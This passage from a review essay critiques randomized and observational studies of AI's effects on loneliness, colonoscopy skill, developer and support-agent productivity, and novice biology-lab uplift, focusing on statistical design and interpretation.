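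The differences are also tiny compared with the standard deviation of loneliness scores, which was 0.77. The P values look too small for 981 people. Even if starting scores explained 90% of the variation in final scores, a difference of 0.03 between two modes would have a P value of about 0.1, not the reported 0.02. The analysis may have treated several records from each person as independent.

A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), included the missing comparison group. It assigned people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, and checked daily that they did. Researchers could test whether heavy use is harmful by also randomizing the amount of use, for instance by limiting some participants to 5 minutes a day and asking others to chat for 20.

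### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors detected at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

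In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI once they were used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial that switched it on some days and off others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

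Although the trial randomly assigned which days had AI, Budzyń and colleagues' study is observational. They compared days without AI before and after the tool was introduced, and all 19 doctors started using it at about the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the workload could have lowered detection and doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience lose a skill in three months.

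The results with AI give another reason for doubt. If AI raises detection by about a fifth, as in the randomized trials, the detection rate should have risen from the original 28.4% to about 34% on days with AI, but it was 25.3% (186 of 734). Doctors may have become less careful on all days, but a change in patients or workload would explain the figures just as well. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI weakened the doctors' unaided work, which would make AI look better than it is in trials where the same doctors examine patients in both arms. If they are right, contamination can exaggerate a tool's benefit as well as hide it.

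Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before the period and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, the share would have fallen to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. It was not randomized either, so a time trend could have hidden a loss.

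A trial could randomly assign half of a group of doctors to use AI for six months while the others worked without it, then have everyone work without it for a month. Season and workload would affect both groups, so a difference between them in the last month would reflect the earlier use of AI. Withdrawing the tool from only half of its regular users would not separate the loss of skill from the loss of the tool's help. Budzyń and colleagues recommend crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in random order. In a crossover trial with only two periods, though, the two groups never work without AI at the same time, so estimating the effect of earlier use would require an assumption about how performance would have changed over time anyway.

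Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations per arm before allowing for clustering by doctor. The spread between the Norwegian doctors suggests an intraclass correlation of about 0.04. With 50 examinations per doctor in the final month, the design effect is about 3, so the trial would need roughly 50 doctors per arm. Using each doctor's earlier detection rate in the analysis would reduce that number.

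### Learning to code with an assistant

People can also fail to gain a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with software developers using an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers and had 35 minutes to write two features. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

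Participants who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the control group. The gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the control group's score, though Anthropic describes the score as 17% lower. The reported effect size implies a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but this difference could be due to chance.

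Unlike the Polish study, this experiment randomized access to AI. But it measured learning over less than an hour, with a quiz immediately afterwards. Participants who relied on the assistant might have caught up the first time they had to fix the code themselves.

The four participants who handed the assistant all the work scored 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions scored 65%. But participants weren't randomly assigned to these approaches, and better programmers may have needed less code from the assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same weakness in other experiments, whose results conflict. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an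 assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked for explanations.

Researchers could test whether the type of help matters by randomly assigning learners to an assistant that only explains or one that also writes the answer.

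## Software developers and support staff with and without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR's later results suggest that AI now speeds up such work, but these results are harder to interpret, partly because many developers no longer want to do half of their work without AI.

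### METR's latest results

In METR's newest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI. The researchers randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

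This compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. A ratio of times can also make a small lead look large. If people with Opus 4.6 made most of their progress in the first four hours, a slightly faster script would put the Fable 5 group hours ahead.

METR has also estimated how much AI speeds up a whole company, though not with a randomized trial. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Their estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies'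 models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic with its own past, so METR had to rule out other causes one at a time. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't easily check the rest because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

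### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared work with and without AI. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

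Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

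| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) |

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the model

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The ratio of times with and without AI, for tasks with the same forecast, is e^β. A 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

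Adjusting for the developers' forecasts matters because the coin flips happened to allow AI on slightly longer tasks. Before this adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flips, so adjusting for the forecasts can't introduce bias.

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the trial's estimate was 119 minutes. They were reasonably good at judging tasks in general, as the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6 both with and without AI. But a developer does each task only once, so they never find out how long it would have taken in the other condition.

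Developers may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and showing no visible activity. Some said the work took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably found it useful in some way.

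### Few people, familiar code and old tools

Coin flips assigned tasks rather than developers, so the evidence about these 16 people comes from 246 separate assignments, and the design effect of a cluster trial doesn't apply. The small number of developers matters more for conclusions about other developers, whom AI may help more or less. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The published interval starts at 2%, so a wider one might include zero.

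Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to overuse it. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks they had often done before. The projects were large and complex, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

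Three of these explanations concern the projects and how well the developers knew them, so Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with a large speed-up on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so they may have lacked practice, but Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours of practice before the trial, and including that developer's tasks brought the estimated speedup for the group with more than 50 hours to roughly zero.

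Some developers didn't follow their assignments, but this probably didn't cause the slowdown measured with AI. They used AI in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it wasn't allowed, and didn't use it in about 16% of those where it was. Both would make the measured effect smaller. Others left tasks unfinished, but the slowdown among developers who finished all of theirs was 21%. Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect of task order. Developers chose the order after tasks were randomly assigned, so they may have done the tasks without AI when they had more energy.

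Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before better models came out. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could speed up the same developers.

### Developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Weighted by precision, the two results average about 6% less time (16% less to 5% more).

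These intervals all include zero. But if the two trials are independent, a change as large as the one from 19% more time in the first to 18% less in the second would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Better tools are the obvious explanation, though more practice with AI could also have contributed. The comparison is imperfect because only 10 of the original 16 developers returned.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and these developers probably expect the most from it. One developer had already expressed this reluctance after the first trial. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some of those who declined might have taken part for more money.

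In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so it saves 27.5% overall. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks the developer submits, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work as a whole.

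Developers also sometimes abandoned a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one developer completed none of these tasks. If they mainly gave up on hard tasks, the remaining ones without AI would be easier, which would make AI appear to save less time than it does. All of these biases would understate the saving, so METR's view that the true saving is larger seems right, though we can't tell from the data how much larger.

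METR's plans for new designs include shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, giving everyone the same task, and assigning AI access by developer instead of by task. In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast.

Surveys avoid the refusal problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they depend on people's beliefs about how much AI helps them, which the first trial found to be wrong. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR measured a slowdown in its own trial. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too sceptical.

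### A coding assistant at three companies

Earlier field experiments assigned AI to developers or teams rather than to tasks. Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025). The version they studied, from 2022 and 2023, mainly suggested how to complete the code a developer was typing.

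| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Assignment | By developer or by team | By developer | By team, with random start dates |
| Period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |

The main outcome was the number of pull requests, pieces of finished work that a developer submits for review. Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised this number by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

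The 26% is an estimate for developers who used Copilot, not for everyone who was offered it. Cui and colleagues divided the effect of being offered Copilot by the difference in use between the two groups, the same method that gave a discouraging result for the AI stethoscope in British practices. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the trial ended in April, earlier than planned, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too.

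The evidence is weaker if the analysis of Microsoft and Accenture ends just before their control groups got access to Copilot. In that analysis, assignment to Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The estimated increase for developers who used Copilot is 20%, with an interval from about −8% to 48%.

The headline figure is more precise because it includes the third company and later months, when everyone at Microsoft could use Copilot but more of the original Copilot group did (75.6% against 64.0% in January 2024). Including those months could distort the estimate because the original group had also had more practice. The method attributes any benefit of that practice to the 12-point difference in use, and so multiplies the benefit by more than eight. Cui and colleagues limit this problem by giving more weight to periods when use differed more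 between the groups.

MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Two of the authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they registered the study only afterwards. GitHub Copilot probably increased the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

### Support agents who got AI at different times

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. During customer chats, an AI tool built on a GPT language model suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

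As in the Copilot trials, newer workers benefited most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an increase of about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The gains were also largest for relatively rare problems, which agents have less experience handling. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers most on familiar kinds of tasks.

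The company introduced the tool in stages, as in a stepped-wedge trial, but didn't randomize the order. If managers started with teams that were about to improve anyway, for instance under a new supervisor, the study's estimate of the tool's effect would include that improvement.

During the study, the software sometimes failed and stopped making suggestions. In these outages, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, especially if they had used it longer and followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from the tool, unlike the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, who scored lower on a quiz after coding with AI.

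### Assigning AI to tasks or to people

METR's first trial, with 16 developers, produced a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide, similar to the 40-point interval for Copilot from nearly 5,000 developers. The Copilot interval was wide partly because use was low and the outcome was noisy, since developers at the three companies often submitted no pull requests for a whole week. METR's design was also more efficient because each developer worked both with and without AI and so acted as their own control.

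Suppose METR had instead assigned AI to half of its developers, each developer had done about 15 tasks, and differences between developers had accounted for 5% of the variation left after adjusting for forecasts. The design effect would have been about 1.7. With the same average result, the confidence interval would have run from 3% less time to 46% more.

The main risk of randomizing by task is contamination. If the support agents' company had switched the tool on for some chats and off for others, agents would have applied what they learned from the tool to the chats without it, as they did during the outages.

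Coding agents create another link between tasks because they can work alone for a long time. If a developer instructs an agent and spends 50 minutes on a different task while it works, the developer might record an hour for the agent's task, or only the ten minutes spent on instructions and checking. METR's participants found such times hard to report. A trial that assigns AI to people rather than to individual tasks doesn't need to divide their time between tasks with and without AI, if the outcome is how much they finish in a week.

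METR expects more developers to refuse to take part if a trial assigns people rather than tasks. Anyone in the control arm, whether assigned alone or with a team, would have to give up AI for all of their work instead of half.

If a trial gives everyone the same task, participants can't withhold the tasks for which they most want AI. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task and found that AI features reduced the time spent on it by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. However, the researchers choose the task in such a trial, and the result may not apply to the rest of an engineer's job.

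### Time saved and value added

A task that takes less time isn't necessarily worth doing. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week analysing data. AI doesn't speed up the analysis, but it can build an interactive chart in one hour instead of 20. The researcher now does 36 hours of analysis and makes four charts. Without AI, this work would have taken 36 + 80 = 116 hours, so the researcher seems 2.9 times as fast. But the original analysis would still take 40 hours. If the researcher chose sensibly, the new week's work is between 1 and 2.9 times as valuable as the old.

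In METR's 2026 survey, the median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. In METR's trials, developers listed their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so they couldn't add tasks to the list because they had it. But they knew they might be able to use AI, which may have influenced what they listed.

Counting output can also overstate the gain from AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model to estimate that the gain for research would be about 2.8 times (8^0.5), if researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else.

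But AI may also make code longer without making it more useful. Kwa found that developers in the 2025 trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, useful output rose by a factor of only 4.4, and the gain estimated with the same model is about 2.1 times. A randomized trial can thus help correct an estimate from ordinary company data, though AI tools had changed a lot by 2026.

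More code also means more work for the colleagues who review it. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent on changes after a review, but not the time reviewers spent. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, again without randomization. They found that the tools made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the companies' software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

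## Novices in a biology laboratory with and without language models

Software developers and support agents used AI for work they could already do. Biosecurity researchers worry that language models could also help untrained people do work they otherwise couldn't, such as making a dangerous virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. But the test measured only the accuracy of the model's answers, and someone who has never used a pipette may not be able to act on them.

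Researchers have since tried to measure the uplift from language models, meaning how much more people can do with them than with the tools they had before. Novices with models did much better on written questions than novices with only the internet, but in the largest laboratory trial they completed the main sequence of tasks no more often.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus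 the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The study also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous.

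In the internet arm, the study's computers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Only four of the 76 people in that arm later reported occasional use of AI for the study. No one in either arm could ask for help by email or on forums. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block risky requests, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

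Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under ID codes, and the team mixed samples from both arms before measuring them. Success depended on laboratory measurements, so a well-written notebook couldn't raise anyone's score, whereas better notes could in the Nairobi clinics.

The success rates below come from the paper and from a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

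| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

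Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The P value was 0.059 in a test for a benefit only, and would be about 0.1 in a test for a difference in either direction. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 2 percentage points lower with models to 29 points higher. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (one-sided P = 0.025). This comparison excludes people based on what they did after random assignment, though each arm lost almost the same number. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

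### What nine completions can show

The main result is imprecise because only nine people completed the core sequence. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of a risk ratio is roughly

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

where a and b are the numbers of people who succeeded in the two arms, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the arms. With four and five completions, 1/a and 1/b come to 0.45, and the terms for the size of the arms subtract less than 0.03. A larger trial would therefore have helped only through the extra completions it brought. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

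The researchers had planned for far higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Their assumption about cell culture was almost right for the internet arm, at 53%. They greatly overestimated success at cloning (58.5% assumed, 18% actual) and virus production (42% assumed, 12% actual). A trial would need about 350 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, based on the sample size formula used for the Kenyan trial and this trial's one-sided test and 90% target.

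The models' arm did better at two of the three core tasks but worse at completing all three. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, the ratios for the three tasks would multiply to about 1.6 in favour of the models. But the same people tended to succeed at every task. Virus production was open only to those who had succeeded at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed all three. If success at those two were independent, about two people in each arm would have managed both, but four did in the models' arm and five in the other. A handful of unusually capable people therefore probably account for most of the completions, and chance decided how many of them got a model.

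### Borrowing evidence from the easier tasks

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combines all five tasks. Its structure is roughly

log-odds that person i succeeds at task j = α_j + u_i + β_j × AI_i

where α_j is how easy the task is, u_i is the person's general skill, and AI_i is 1 for someone with language models and 0 for someone without. The term for skill allows for the same people succeeding at several tasks. The effect of the language models, β_j, can differ between tasks, but the analysis treats the five effects as draws from one distribution. As in the Kenyan trial's analysis of its clinics, this pulls each estimate towards the common average, most strongly for tasks with few successes.

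The analysis estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

These figures depend on the assumption that language models help about equally with each task. By the published rates, 217 of the 279 successes in the trial came from cell culture and the liquid-handling warm-up, so the pooled estimate's implications for virus production are based largely on easier work. The estimate for a "typical" task also extrapolates from five tasks the researchers picked to tasks that nobody tried. Similar analyses with different structures gave similar pooled estimates, which supports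 the arithmetic but doesn't test whether language models help equally across tasks. The pooled result is still the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit and makes a threefold one unlikely.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step with models than without. The exception was the last step of cloning. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so having a few more people who were good at the work could give one arm a lead at nearly every step. When the researchers analyzed how far each person got in each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

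### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

The effect may have been small because laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models came to think less of them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

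Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that bad advice mattered too. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and reread the trial's conversations and notebooks with researchers at RAND, a policy research institute. They focused on cloning, which participants had to plan on a computer before doing anything by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options, and only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt, of whom 12 succeeded.

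Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that couldn't have worked. Excluding them, 12 of 29 people succeeded at the hands-on stage, or 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. That rate may be too high for novices as a whole, since people who planned well were probably also better at the hands-on work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at answering badly written questions. This study also measured only offline accuracy, but its findings make the 2025 result a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

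How people used the models may also have affected the results. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although models can comment on photographs. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but this comparison was not randomized, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

### Much better answers on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices much the same generation of models but had them work only at a computer. Participants worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and just over 17% for those with models, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper reports a figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that interval is for an odds ratio.

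Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions. The researchers alternated each person between the two conditions instead of assigning conditions at random, so participants could tell which came next. The researchers did randomly assign another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience and mostly did one long task each. Comparing each novice's results across the two conditions removes differences in ability between people, but ten people are a small sample for judging novices in general.

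Novices using language models beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this comparison may favour the novices.

Models working alone often did even better than novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices must often have failed to get a right answer from the models or rejected one they got. Novices using models did better than models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but a few participants found those questions posted in full online.

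### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet. Each participant had two attempts at a routine three-day procedure with bacteria.

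On the first attempt, three of the five novices with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had no effect, a lead at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the control group, but one success on the first attempt and one more on the second add up to two. Experts gave brief help to anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like this should describe how uplift happens rather than rely on significance tests.

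The pilot also revealed a fault that wouldn't show up in a written test. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could process video and sound, repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 | 10 |
| Work | Questions and coding on a computer | Five laboratory tasks | One laboratory procedure |
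| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours | About three days per attempt |
| Measure | Share of answers correct | All three core tasks completed | Success on first attempt |
| With models | About 17% | 5.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% | 1 of 5 |

A person taking a written test can score a point by copying the model's answer without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, a novice who gets a correct answer still has to recognize it among wrong ones, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong.

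The result also depends on what information the comparison group can find. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets, on designing virology experiments, every participant received the scientific paper that contained the key information. Participants with models lost their advantage on this set, averaging 53.4% compared with 58.2% for those without. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models weaken this result, but it fits the idea that much of the uplift on computer-based tasks comes from finding information. The laboratory novices without models had eight weeks to find information and plenty of instructional videos.

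A shorter trial might have shown a larger benefit for cell culture, because people without models were slower but partly caught up. A longer trial might have produced enough completions in cloning and virus production to reveal a difference. The right length depends on whether the concern is someone working for a weekend or for a year.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend using a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. This works well if AI makes a nearly impossible task achievable. If nobody in Active Site's internet arm had finished the core sequence, five completions in the language model arm would have been statistically significant under the trial's test. Five people in the internet arm did finish, so the model arm would have needed about 13 completions to reach significance. But if AI helps only modestly, almost nobody in either arm will complete a very hard task, and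 a task that about half of people complete gives more information.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the trial's main result to predict it. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

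| Median forecast of people completing all core tasks | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. Their forecast for the internet arm was more than four times the actual result, so they mostly misjudged the novices rather than the AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to begin.

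The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

A small change seems right because the trial's interval includes a more than twofold increase in the success rate, and laboratory skill is only one of the things an outbreak would require. But the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without.

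### Whether to test experts instead

Novices may well be the wrong people to study, because some of the best-known biological attackers had scientific training. Graduates led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. A trained person who lacks one piece of knowledge might need only a little help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

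Experts would then get dangerous help from a model before novices did, so a developer that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would respond late.

The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million, expert or novice, wanted to kill a great many people. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 or so with a doctorate in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same total risk. That is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero, as it may be for the whole of a real attack. In that case, the risk from novices depends on how much AI raises that chance, which a novice trial measures.

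Experts may also gain less. According to the review, specialists are likely to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, rather than new abilities. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that working researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. In Active Site's trial, earlier experience of biology didn't clearly change the effect of models on cell culture, but this is weak evidence about experts because nobody in the trial had more than two weeks' practice.

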